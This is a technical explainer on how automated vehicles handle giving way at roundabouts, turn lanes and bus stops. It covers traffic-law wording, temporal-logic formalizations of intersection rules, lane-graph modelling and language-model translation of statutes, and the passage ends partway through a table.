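# Yielding and lane choice for automated vehicles at roundabouts, turn lanes and bus stops

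## The three duties and the parts of a driving system that must carry them out

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer system steers, accelerates and brakes for all or part of a journey. On public roads it has to follow traffic rules that legislators wrote for human drivers. Three of these rules apply on many trips through a town. The vehicle must get into the correct lane before a turn, yield to other traffic at a roundabout, and make room for a bus leaving its stop.

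A ten-minute drive can involve all three duties. Suppose a car in an English town, where traffic keeps to the left, has to turn right at the end of a residential street. Under Rule 179 in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, a chapter of the Highway Code for England, Scotland and Wales, well before the turn the driver should signal and move to just left of the middle of the road, or into the space marked for right-turning traffic. The car then reaches a roundabout, which it will leave by an exit to the right. Under Rules 185 and 186, it should approach in the right-hand lane with its right indicator on, give priority to traffic coming from its right, keep to the right on the roundabout, and signal left after passing the exit before its own. On the high street beyond, a bus stands at a stop with its indicator flashing. Under Rule 223, in the chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*,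 the car should give priority to the bus if that is safe.

### What "give way" means

The standard definition comes from the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty usually called the Vienna Convention. States that join it agree in Article 3 to keep their road rules in line with it "in substance", though they may add others. Under a later amendment, Article 34bis, an automated driving system can satisfy the treaty's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, as long as the system complies with the technical rules and operating law of the country it is in.

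Article 1 defines giving way, or "yielding" in American usage. A driver who has to give way "must not continue or resume his advance or manoeuvre" if that might compel other drivers to change their direction or speed "abruptly". The companion treaty on road signs contains nearly the same sentence (United Nations, 1978).

An engineer will eventually have to turn this wording into code, so each term matters. "Continue or resume" covers both a car that is still rolling and one waiting at the line. "Might" means that a driver can break the duty by creating a risk, even if the other car does not have to brake. "Compel" means that one's own movement must cause the other driver's reaction. If a car brakes for a red light further on, the car that pulled out has not compelled it to brake. "Drivers" includes cyclists, because the treaty counts them as drivers. Pedestrians fall outside this definition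 and have their own article.

The definition allows an entering driver to make others slow down a little, but not abruptly. Suppose a car on the ring of a roundabout travels at 10 metres per second and is 30 metres from the point where an entering car will cross its path. The entering car needs four seconds to get clear, but the circulating car will arrive in three if it keeps its speed. Slowing steadily at 1.25 metres per second squared is enough to avoid the entering car, and few people would call that abrupt. If the circulating car is only 20 metres away, it has to brake twice as hard, to a standstill. The entering driver has then very probably failed to give way, but the treaty gives no figure for when braking becomes abrupt.

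The definition also doesn't require a stop. A car may enter without stopping if nobody is near enough for it to disturb. The Highway Code treats stopping and giving way separately. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a Stop sign whatever the traffic, while Rule 172 requires drivers coming out across broken white lines only to give way to traffic on the main road. Article 18 of the treaty adds that drivers must approach an intersection slowly enough to be able to stop for vehicles with priority (right of way).

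Builders of driving systems also have to respect the difference between stop signs and yield signs. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving program on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that marks both signs with the same type of line. Because yield signs are much more common there, the team treated every such line as a yield line, where the car should stop only if it has to let someone pass. This is reasonable for Tartu, but it gives the program no reason to stop at a stop sign on an empty road.

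Road users who have priority must still take care. Under Article 15 of the treaty, which covers buses, a bus driver must signal and avoid any risk of accident even where others have to let the bus pull out.

### Duties to people and duties to lanes

The drive through the town mixes two kinds of obligation, and they behave differently enough that a system needs different machinery for each.

A driver owes a yield duty to another road user. The duty exists only while that road user is present, and it depends on their position and speed. A car entering an empty roundabout has no one to yield to until a motorcycle appears on the ring. To carry out this duty, an automated vehicle must continuously watch the scene and predict how other road users will move over the next few seconds.

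A lane duty depends on the route and the road markings. Under Article 16 of the treaty, a driver turning towards the near side keeps close to that edge of the road. A driver turning to the other side moves close to the centreline, or to the far edge on a one-way road. These positions don't depend on other vehicles, so a system with a good map can work out its lane long before it reaches the turn. Local markings take priority, however. Rule 186 gives its lane advice for roundabouts "unless signs or markings indicate otherwise", so an arrow on the road can change which lane is correct.

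Both duties apply whenever a car has to change lanes to satisfy a lane duty. Article 14 requires a driver who moves sideways to make sure first that this will not endanger anyone behind, ahead or about to pass. A car can therefore be required to be in the right-hand lane but forbidden to move there because the lane is full. A human driver in that position usually waits for a space or misses the turn, but a program needs an instruction for what to do.

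### Binding rules and advice

The Highway Code's *Introduction* distinguishes legal requirements from advice. Rules that use MUST or MUST NOT are legal requirements, with a reference to the statute underneath. Breaking one is a criminal offence that can lead to a fine, penalty points, loss of the licence or, in the worst cases, prison. Words such as "should" or "do not" mark advice. Ignoring advice does not in itself lead to prosecution, but a court may use the failure as evidence when deciding who was liable for a collision.

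Rule H2 uses "MUST" for giving way to pedestrians on a zebra crossing and "should" for giving way to those waiting to use it. Giving way can therefore change from advice to a legal requirement during a single manoeuvre, if a waiting pedestrian steps onto the crossing.

Much of the English drive is governed by advice. Rule 179 on position before a right turn and Rule 185 on roundabout priority use "should", as do the rules on lane choice at the roundabout. Rule 223 on buses has no MUST either. Road markings can make a duty firmer, as the broken white lines in Rule 172 do. A car programmed with only the MUST rules would drift across lanes and cut off buses, and its owner or maker would be in a weak position in court. Treating all the advice as absolute would also be wrong, since Rule 223 applies only when giving priority is safe.

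The treaty's articles on turning and on intersections use "shall", but Article 15, on buses, only recommends what national laws should contain. A driver's duty to let a bus pull out therefore depends on whether and how the country adopted that recommendation.

### From sensors to steering

Most engineers describe a driving system as a chain of parts. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The bus on the high street shows what each part does.

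Sensing collects raw input from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Perception turns that input into objects with a place, a size and a speed, such as a stationary bus, eleven metres long, at the left edge of the road. Kapse points out that the object detector in such a chain typically outputs only a box around the object and a label for its type, which drops context that later parts could use. That context is essential for the bus duty, because a bus with its indicator flashing calls for a different response from one that is still loading passengers. The program that Sisask and colleagues trained receives the position, heading, length, width and speed of each nearby vehicle, but not its type or indicator state, so it could recognise a bus only by its size and could not tell from these inputs that the bus was signalling.

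The system also needs a map in the form of a lane graph, in which each lane is a node and a link runs from one lane to another wherever a vehicle may legally drive from the first into the second. The Tartu map has 436 kilometres of lanes in this form, with lines marking where a vehicle may have to stop for a light, a sign or a crossing. The system searches the graph for a route, and that route largely determines the car's lane duties. For example, if only the right-hand approach lane links to the wanted exit, the car has to be in that lane.

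Prediction forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes it as the step between recognising those road users and choosing a path among them. Yield duties depend heavily on prediction because the treaty's test concerns what another driver might have to do in the near future.

The planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and the controller carries out that choice using the steering, throttle and brakes. Planners often have two layers. The first picks a manoeuvre, such as "wait behind the bus", and the second computes the exact path. Either layer can apply legal duties, the first by excluding forbidden manoeuvres and the second by setting limits on the path.

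### Planners that people write and planners that learn

In a hand-written planner, engineers write explicit rules for what the car does, such as slowing to a stop at a red light or waiting if a vehicle on the ring is too close. If the car cuts off a bus, someone can find the line of code responsible. However, the rules must cover many situations, and Nebot and Berrio Perez note that engineers may spend years adding special cases for rare events that human drivers handle by intuition. Kapse adds that a mistake in an early step, such as misreading a traffic light, carries through to the final path.

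A learned policy is a planner whose behaviour comes from training. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers in that function until its output is good driving. Some learned systems replace the whole chain. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. A system like that has no line of code that governs buses.

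The division is not strict. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, survey recent learned systems and find that many still contain maps, object lists and even separate safety filters. They call these systems "end-to-end" because every part is trained to serve the final driving plan. They also note that the same camera image can call for different actions depending on whether the car is to go left, right or straight on, so a policy given only the image cannot determine which lane to take. Developers solved this by feeding the route instruction to the network along with the image.

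Three training methods are common in this field. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy what human drivers did in recorded drives. Reinforcement learning lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and adjusts it to get more reward for things like progress and fewer penalties for things like collisions. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which one policy controls all the vehicles in a scene, so it learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulators that work this way. Developers can combine these methods, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence of imitation learning first, then reinforcement learning for the rare cases.

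Experiments are needed to show how well any of these methods teaches a car to give way. A policy trained by imitation learns the habits of the drivers it copies, including the bad ones. Training on rewards gives a policy no direct incentive to follow a duty that neither the reward nor the other traffic enforces.

### Where the duties resist a machine

All three duties are easy enough to explain to a learner driver but hard to build into a machine, partly because they refer to what other people intend. A car waiting at a roundabout has to predict whether the vehicle on the ring is about to leave or carry on round. The indicator helps, but the Highway Code warns in Rule 185 that others may signal wrongly or not at all, and in Rule 170 that a driver should not assume a vehicle signalling left will turn. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas,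 Keser and Knoll, 2025) notes that many prediction models rely on the assumption that other drivers obey the law. This keeps the forecasts manageable but fails in the cases where a forecast matters most. Too much caution is also a problem. The paper describes a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop and so might sit there forever.

The duties also differ between countries, and the same wording can have opposite effects. "Give way to the right" is the treaty's default at unmarked intersections in countries that drive on the right. Traffic there goes anticlockwise round a roundabout, so without signs, circulating cars would have to give way to entering cars, which come from their right. In Britain traffic goes clockwise, and priority from the right protects the circulating cars. The treaty's recommendation on buses covers regular public-transport vehicles leaving marked stops in built-up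 areas, while Rule 223 also covers coaches and trams and has no such limit on location. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents a way to adapt a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map. The map supplies the lanes, but a local rule about buses has to come from another source, such as the reward.

Finally, the rules leave some measurements to judgement. Article 15 recommends that drivers "slow down and if necessary stop" for the bus, subject to Article 17, under which nobody may brake abruptly except for safety. Neither article specifies how much slowing is enough, or how close the car must be before stopping would count as abrupt. Engineers have turned similar wording into numbers. Manas and colleagues report that one team converted Germany's "sufficient distance" between cars into a formula, using court rulings and the local rule of thumb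 of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. Another team took its thresholds from statistics on how people drive. There is no equally convenient figure for "abruptly". Sisask and colleagues penalise their simulated cars for accelerating or braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, but that is a comfort limit on the car's own movement, while the legal question is how the braking affects the other driver.

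## Writing a traffic law as a condition a computer can check

A computer can check whether a car was on a certain stretch of road at a certain moment, how fast it was moving and how far away the next car was, but it cannot directly check whether the car "gave way". Formalizing a traffic rule means rewriting it using only conditions that a computer can check directly. A planner can then use the formalized rule to discard illegal plans, and a rule checker, also called a monitor, can use it to list the violations in a recorded drive.

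### Four steps from statute to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) describe a widely used procedure in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, which covers the rules for German motorways. They first extracted each rule from the German road traffic regulation (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO), the Vienna Convention, court decisions and the advice of lawyers. The regulation is too vague to use alone. They argue that this is partly because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so it can work with a more exact rule.

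Next they made each rule concrete, still in ordinary language, and wrote down the situation in which it applies. One paragraph of law may hold several rules that need separate treatment. Section 4(1) of the StVO, for example, covers both the distance to the car ahead and when a driver may brake. The distance rule roughly requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if they stop suddenly, and to restore that distance within a set time if someone cuts in. Without the clause about cutting in, a car would break the rule the instant another driver squeezed in front. Lawyers can check a text like this, but few of them could check a formula.

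The third step defines predicates, which are statements about the scene that are true or false at each moment, such as "the two vehicles are in the same lane". The fourth step joins the predicates into a formula that matches the plain-language version.

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a simple way to handle exceptions. They split a rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the car must then do), and write it as "always, if the premise holds, the conclusion holds". They add each exception to the premise with a "not" in front of it. German drivers must keep as far right as possible, except in dense traffic and on multi-lane roads in towns, so the premise has to include "traffic is not dense" and "the car is not on a multi-lane road in a town". If the engineer leaves out an exception, the monitor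 will report violations by drivers who obeyed the law.

### What a yield rule has to specify

Yield rules need more care than most because they involve two road users and a stretch of time. An engineer can prepare any of them for formalization by answering six questions. The table gives the answers for two rules. One is "right before left", the German default at intersections without signs. The other comes from California's driver handbook. Karimi and Duggirala (2020) turned parts of that handbook into code in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*.

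| Question | Right before left (Germany) | T-junction without signs (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | The driver coming from the left | The driver on the road that ends at the junction |
| To whom? | A vehicle coming from that driver's right on a crossing path | Traffic and pedestrians on the through road |
| Where? | An intersection where neither vehicle has priority by sign | A T-junction with no stop or yield sign |
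| What starts the duty? | Both vehicles are approaching | Someone on the through road is close enough to matter |
| What ends it? | The other vehicle has cleared the shared piece of road | The other road user has passed |
| Exceptions? | Working traffic lights | None stated; the rule itself overrides "yield to the right" |

Statutes usually make clear who owes the duty, to whom and where, but they tend not to specify when it starts and ends. For the Californian rule, Karimi and Duggirala used advice elsewhere in the handbook, which tells drivers entering traffic to look for a gap of about half a block in a city and a full block on a highway. They concluded that the duty applies only to cars on the through road within about that distance.

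The required action can also vary. Under the handbook's rules, drivers at a yield sign slow down and prepare to stop, but when two vehicles meet on a steep road too narrow for passing, the one facing downhill yields by reversing. They therefore recommend choosing one kind of location and formalizing all its rules together, instead of defining "yield" once for the whole handbook.

With the six answers in hand, most yield rules at junctions fit one pattern:

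```
always: if the duty applies and no exception holds,
        then the car stays off the shared piece of road
        or uses it without disturbing the other road user
```

The hard part is "without disturbing".

### The German intersection rules

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) applied the four steps to German intersections, with help from lawyers at the University of Würzburg. The paper explains in detail how to turn a duty to give way into a calculation.

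They start with the map. Its basic unit is the lanelet, a short piece of lane with left and right boundaries and one driving direction. Each lanelet links to the ones before, after and beside it, and a chain of linked lanelets forms a lane. The result is a lane graph with exact geometry. Labels mark whether each lanelet leads into the intersection, lies inside it or leads out of it. For each approach, the map also records which other approach is to its left. It assigns stop lines, signs and traffic lights to the incoming lanelets.

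To determine who has priority, the team gave each sign a number for each direction a vehicle might take. The higher number wins.

| Sign on the approach | Turning left | Going straight | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road, or priority at the next intersection | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| "Right before left" sign, or no sign | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Yield | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow (right turn allowed on red after stopping) | – | – | 0 |

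Small supplementary signs show where a priority road bends. If it bends left, a vehicle following it to the left gets a priority value of 5 and the other vehicles on that road get 4. When several signs apply at once, a second number in the table decides which one counts, and a supplementary sign outranks the general sign above it. The numbers are a legal interpretation. For example, they rank a car at a yield sign above a car at a stop sign, and an engineer in another country would have to check whether this matches local law.

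Two predicates follow from the table. "Has priority" is true if one vehicle's number is higher than the other's, and "same priority" is true if neither is higher. A third predicate describes the conflict area, the piece of road that both paths cover. A car is in the conflict area with another vehicle if the two came from different approaches and the car occupies part of the intersection that lies on the other's path but outside its own lane. Suppose a car crosses a main road at a yield sign while a van approaches on the main road. The car is in the conflict area as soon as any part of it covers the van's lane inside the intersection.

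The formulas also have to refer to time, so the team used metric temporal logic. It treats a drive as a series of snapshots and adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

| Operator | Meaning | Where the rules use it |
|---|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now on | Every rule begins with it |
| G with an interval, such as [0, 3 s] | At every moment in the next three seconds | Standing still at a stop line |
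| F with an interval, such as [0, 1 s] | At some moment in the next second | Another vehicle about to reach the conflict area |
| X | At the next snapshot | The stop line is ahead now and no longer ahead at the next snapshot, so the car is passing it |
| O | At some moment in the past | The car has already made its stop |
| S ("since") | One condition has held ever since another did | The car could have stopped in time ever since the light turned yellow |

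The stop rule combines them. Whenever a car passes a stop line at a stop sign and no traffic light is operating, there must be an earlier moment (O) from which the car stood still behind the line for three seconds (G with an interval). "Behind the line" means within one metre of it, and "still" means slower than 0.1 metres per second, which allows for measurement error.

The most important formula defines what it means for the car under examination, which engineers call the ego vehicle, not to endanger another one. With shortened names it reads:

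```
not_endanger(ego, other) =
   ( in_conflict_area(ego, other)  ⇒  not causes_braking(ego, other)
                                      and not F[0, 1.0 s] in_conflict_area(other, ego) )
   and
   ( in_conflict_area(other, ego)  ⇒  not F[0, 0.5 s] in_conflict_area(ego, other) )
```

The upper half covers an ego vehicle that goes first. It must not make the other vehicle brake while it is in the conflict area, and the other vehicle must not arrive there within one second after it leaves. The lower half covers an ego vehicle that goes second, which must leave a gap of at least half a second after the other vehicle has gone. If the car at the yield sign goes first and clears the van's lane at second 3.0, it has broken the rule if the van gets there at second 3.6, but not if the van gets there at second 4.2 without braking.

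"Right before left", which the paper labels R-IN3, then becomes:

```
G( ego_comes_from_left_of(other) and no_active_traffic_light
   and turning_directions(ego, other) and same_priority(ego, other)
   ⇒  G not_endanger(ego, other)  or  not on_intersection(ego) )
```

Here "turning_directions" stands for a list of cases, such as the ego vehicle turning left while the other vehicle goes straight. The conclusion holds if the ego vehicle is either not on the intersection, because it is still waiting, or on it and endangering nobody from that moment on.

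The priority rule, R-IN4, has the same conclusion, and its premise is that the other vehicle has the higher number. It excludes left turns across oncoming traffic, which have their own rule. A monitor evaluates each of these formulas separately for every other vehicle at the intersection.

A car that never enters the intersection always satisfies both rules. If four cars reach an unsigned crossroads together, each has another on its right, and all four can comply by standing still. The formulas forbid wrong entries but never require a car to go, so a planner needs something else to make the car move and a way to break the tie.

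The formulas also depend on future events, such as when the van arrives. A monitor checking a recording can find the arrival time later in the data, but the planner in a moving car has to predict it, along with the direction in which the van will turn. Maierhofer and colleagues also use hindsight to determine the other vehicle's path, which they take to be the lane it occupies for most of its recorded trajectory. Even a correct formula can therefore give wrong answers on the road if the prediction is wrong.

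### How "endanger" became numbers

The definition of endangering depends on four figures. Two are the margins of 1.0 second before the other vehicle arrives and 0.5 seconds after it leaves. The other two define "causes braking", which means that the other vehicle's front is no more than 15 metres behind the ego vehicle's rear, measured along the other vehicle's path, and that the other vehicle is decelerating at 1 metre per second squared or more.

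Maierhofer and colleagues support the definition as a whole with two sections of the StVO, a legal commentary and a ruling of the higher regional court in Schleswig. They list the figures as "user-defined parameters" and give no source for them. So the law supports the idea that a driver must leave a margin and not make others brake, but the engineers chose the size of that margin.

That choice has a large effect. Suppose the ego vehicle needs four seconds to clear the conflict area and another car approaches at 10 metres per second. The other car must not arrive before second five, so at constant speed it has to be at least 50 metres away. If its driver slows steadily by just under the permitted 1 metre per second squared, 37.5 metres is enough. If the limit is 2 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 25 metres, but the other car has to brake almost to a standstill. Whether the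 same entry is lawful can therefore depend on a limit for which nobody has given a legal reason.

The chosen figures are strict enough that the gentle braking in the previous section's roundabout example, 1.25 metres per second squared, would count as a violation at an intersection. It exceeds the limit at close range, and the one-second margin is missing.

The thresholds are lax in another case. A driver doing 50 kilometres per hour sees a car pull out 40 metres ahead and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The driver stops after about 24 metres, some 16 metres short of the car. The formula counts braking only within 15 metres, so under it the car that pulled out has endangered nobody, though the treaty's definition of giving way almost certainly covers this case.

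The test also does not account for why a driver brakes, so if a driver slowed down to turn right a few metres behind the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle would count as having forced that driver to brake.

Better-founded figures can come from several sources, each with a weakness. Court rulings are the most authoritative, but each depends on the facts of its case. The StVO, for example, requires an overtaking car to be "substantially" faster than the one it passes. Esterle and colleagues found a ruling that set the difference at 10 kilometres per hour for trucks and, for lack of a better figure, used it for cars.

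Thresholds can also come from enforcement practice. Manas and colleagues describe a project that allowed a 5 per cent tolerance on speed limits because the police do. Statistics on real drivers are plentiful, but using them to set thresholds makes common behaviour the standard. In the German and Chinese recordings that Esterle and colleagues examined, roughly one lane change in four left less than a safe distance to the vehicle behind. A threshold fitted to those drivers would allow many of these unsafe lane changes.

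Whoever builds or judges a rule checker should therefore ask for the origin of each number, and for the results when the number changes.

### What the recorded traffic showed

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules by running a monitor on drone recordings of two German intersections with signs. Almost all drivers obeyed the priority rule and gave way to oncoming traffic when turning left. About 90 per cent satisfied the stop rule. The rest mostly rolled through at low speed, or stopped on the line or just past it.

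The 90 per cent compliance rate overstates how well drivers obeyed the stop sign. The rule has the form "if a car passes a stop line at a stop sign, then …", and in logic such a statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. Most vehicles in the recordings never came to the stop sign, so they count as compliant. If only a fifth of the vehicles had faced the sign, for example, an overall failure rate of 10 per cent would mean that half of that fifth had failed to stop properly.

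Esterle and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting violations as a share of the time during which the premise was true. Unsafe lane changes are a very small share of a whole recording, but by the second measure they make up a quarter of all lane changes.

High compliance with the priority rule is also weak evidence that its thresholds are right, since a formula that is too lenient would produce the same result. Low compliance is easier to interpret because, as Esterle and colleagues note, a rule that nearly everyone breaks probably contains a mistake. Replaying real traffic helped them find errors in their predicates.

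For traffic lights, Maierhofer and colleagues used simulated drivers with random behaviour, about 18 per cent of whom broke the rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. Because recordings and simulations may miss some situations, they also built test scenes by hand for every rule. Such scenes show that a formula gives the intended answer in the cases its writers thought of. The paper gives no figure from the recordings for "right before left".

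The formalization would need to be extended to cover driving in a town centre. It leaves out buses, cyclists, pedestrians, rail vehicles, pedestrian crossings and signals by police officers, as well as congestion, waiting inside the intersection and behaviour on the approach. It also assumes that the ego vehicle has an unobstructed view of the intersection, whereas a real car often has to creep forward to see past a hedge or a parked van.

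### What other formal languages can express

Metric temporal logic is one of several languages for writing traffic rules, and each makes some parts of a rule easy to express and others awkward.

| Language | Good at | Weak at |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Order of events: "until", "next", "always" | Durations in seconds |
| Metric temporal logic | Order and duration | Degrees of violation; detailed geometry |
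| Signal temporal logic | How far a car is from breaking a rule | Rules without a natural measurement |
| Spatial logic | Who occupies which stretch of road | Time, which needs a separate tool |
| Answer set programming | General rules with special cases; finding the lawful action | Time, which the programmer must put into the predicates |

Esterle and colleagues used linear temporal logic, which can state that one thing holds until another happens but not that it holds for two seconds. This was enough to express the German zipper rule, under which cars from a lane that ends join the neighbouring lane one at a time. Their formula requires that, after the merge, a car in the continuing lane is no longer directly behind the car it was following, because one from the other lane has come in between. About 1 per cent of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2 per cent in the Chinese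 ones broke the rule. They also found a gap in the StVO, which gives the main carriageway of a motorway the right of way and does not list the zipper rule as an exception. They left the formulas for right of way and lane choice to later work.

In linear temporal logic, Rule 172 of the British Highway Code can be written as a statement that a vehicle entering past broken white lines or a give-way sign must "give-way" to the main road, but "give-way" is only a label with no definition. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) uses British junction rules as a test case for a spatial logic that aims to define such terms geometrically. The logic divides the road into segments and distinguishes the space a car occupies from the space it intends to use, called its claim. Formulas describe what lies ahead, such as "my car, then free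 road, then a stop sign".

Under Rule 170, drivers should wait for a safe gap. Schwammberger and Alves define the gap as free space at least as long as the car. The definition doesn't include speed, so an empty stretch of junction qualifies even if a lorry will reach it in a second. A separate check compares the car's claim with the space that others occupy or claim, which catches the lorry as long as the car knows the lorry's intentions. With human drivers, the car has to infer them. The model treats pedestrians as fixed objects that block the whole width of the road, because its map has no pavements for them to step from.

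Karimi and Duggirala chose answer set programming, in which the programmer lists facts and rules and a solver derives what follows. One of their rules requires a vehicle at the intersection to yield to one already inside it. The solver can work out the lawful action at any moment, whereas a monitor only reports violations afterwards. They connected the rules to CARLA, a driving simulator whose built-in drivers pass through unsigned junctions one at a time. More traffic got through with the formal rules than with the built-in drivers.

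The methods also differ in how they handle exceptions. In the method of Esterle and colleagues, the rule does not apply to a car inside an exception, so the monitor reports nothing. Manas and colleagues describe an alternative by Manas and Paschke, who keep a base rule and place exceptions above it in layers. For example, the base rule might forbid crossing a solid line, and an exception might allow a car to cross it with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. The monitor then records that the car crossed the line and why it was allowed to, which an investigator would want to know after a collision. When two duties conflict and neither is an exception to the other, they need to be ranked, which is a separate problem.

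### Letting a language model translate the statute

All of this work is slow. In an October 2025 survey, Manas and colleagues found that most projects cover only part of the rules, such as motorway driving or basic signals, and they call encoding and maintaining one country's full code daunting. Large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, are an obvious candidate for the job, but Manas and colleagues note that they can misread exceptions or invent rules, and that nobody yet knows how to certify a system that relies on one.

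TR2MTL, an early attempt from 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn German and Vienna Convention traffic rules into metric temporal logic. It got about 73 per cent right, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025).

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to write 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line in Prolog, a programming language made of logical rules. Given 19 worked examples and then the rule in ordinary English, the model got 12 of the 20 right. With the rule in semi-formal English, it got 11. The best result, 15, came from a prompt without examples that had the model identify who must do what, then describe the road scene in words, then write the code. The best method beat the next by three rules, so the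 ranking is less certain than the overall level of error.

In one case the model mistakenly wrote "and" where the law meant "or". It translated vague phrases into predicates such as "safe distance" but left the distance undefined, because the statute gives no number. It also tended to turn rules like "stop until the light turns green" into plain prohibitions, since Prolog has no built-in notion of time. These mistakes are relevant to formalizing a duty to yield, which consists largely of vague phrases and conditions over time.

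These 20 translations could be checked by hand, but a whole statute needs an automatic test, such as the one in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026). A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that can prove whether two formulas always agree, compares the two logic versions. If they differ, a model judges which translation lost the meaning, and the system repeats that step, up to three times.

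On 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, the two versions agreed at the first attempt for 44.7 per cent of rules with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 61.3 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Repair raised agreement to 85.3 and 82.7 per cent respectively. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed, agreement reached 90.7 per cent.

The two formulas can agree and still be wrong. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the English version lacks it too, and the second formula matches the first. One author judged 25 of Claude's formalizations, from traffic law and Texas wildlife law, without knowing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful to the law and one had a detail wrong. Of the 11 that had failed, eight were faithful. In this small sample, the test rejected many faithful formulas but passed only one unfaithful formula.

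Some of the rules that were hard to repair needed a predicate that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions. The round trip could reverse the meaning of an exception, and numerical limits that depend on another quantity tended to lose that dependence. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule alone, although statutes often refer to one another.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, use a language model instead of a formula. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to tag each with the road situations it covers. The tags come from a tree of 227 categories, such as "T-intersection". Given a scene, the system retrieves every provision whose tags all match the scene and has the model list what the car must and must not do.

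Without the training, the model found nearly all the right tags, but only about one in five of its choices was correct. The training raised that share to about three in four. The final lists of duties scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. These scores measure how many words the lists share with lists written by people, not how many of the duties are legally correct.

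The team also built the derived requirements into a monitor and used it at a competition for automated vehicles, where real cars drove on real roads among computer-generated traffic. More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority.

The newer models now available will probably make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or", but they will not find a number in a statute that has none. Manas and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement, in which legal experts write the rules in a restricted form of English and an ordinary program converts them into metric temporal logic in a fixed way. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even formulas that pass their test should not be used in autonomous systems until an expert in formal methods has reviewed them. A traffic lawyer should also review formulas for a duty to yield, because a solver can prove that two formulas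 agree on a one-second margin but not that one second is enough.

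## Choosing the lane before a turn

A map can store most of what a lane rule refers to, so the hard part is timing. The car has to be in the required lane before a certain point, and traffic in the next lane determines how long the lane change takes.

### What the codes require

Traffic codes broadly agree on where a car should be before it turns. Article 16 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* requires the car to be as close as possible to the near edge of the road for a near-side turn, and as close as possible to the centreline for a turn to the other side. It also requires near-side turns to be as tight as possible.

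Section 9 of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013) requires drivers turning right to keep "möglichst weit rechts" (as far right as possible). Drivers turning left must move "bis zur Mitte" (up to the middle), or as far left as possible on a one-way road. Drivers must get into position "rechtzeitig" (in good time) and check the traffic behind them before moving over.

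California's *Vehicle Code section 22100* requires right-turning drivers to approach and turn "as close as practicable to the right-hand curb or edge of the roadway". Drivers turning left must approach along the left edge of the "extreme left-hand lane" open to their direction. The word "practicable" allows for a parked car at the kerb or a long lorry that has to swing wide. A planner can therefore treat the exact distance from the edge as a preference and the lane itself as fixed.

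Article 5 of the treaty obliges road users to follow signs and markings even where these seem to contradict other traffic rules. In California, a driver may turn right from any extra lane that signs or markings set aside for right turns. The *Oregon Revised Statutes* make it an offence to disobey any traffic control device, or to turn left from another lane where the road has a special median lane for left turns.

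The codes differ more on which lane a car should turn into. The treaty only requires the car to enter the new road on the correct side. Oregon requires a driver turning left to enter the "extreme left-hand lane" available, while California accepts any "lane lawfully available". If the new road has two lanes in the car's direction, a car in California may turn left directly into the right-hand lane, which saves a lane change if its next turn is to the right. It then crosses the path of oncoming cars turning right into the same road. Germany requires drivers turning left to let those oncoming cars go first.

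### Links, bans and costs

A route search over the lane graph finds the route whose links have the lowest total weight, usually measured in seconds. The graph must therefore represent each lane rule as a link, a missing link (a ban) or a weight.

| Rule | Form in the lane graph |
|---|---|
| Turn right from the lane beside the kerb | A turn link from that lane only |
| Extra lanes marked for the same turn | A turn link from each marked lane |
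| Arrow allowing only straight-on traffic | No turn link from that lane |
| Solid line that drivers may not cross | No lane-change link along its length |
| Left turn into the leftmost lane (Oregon) | One link out of the turn |
| Left turn into any available lane (California) | One link for each lane of the new road |
| Distance from the kerb within the lane | A cost that rises with distance |

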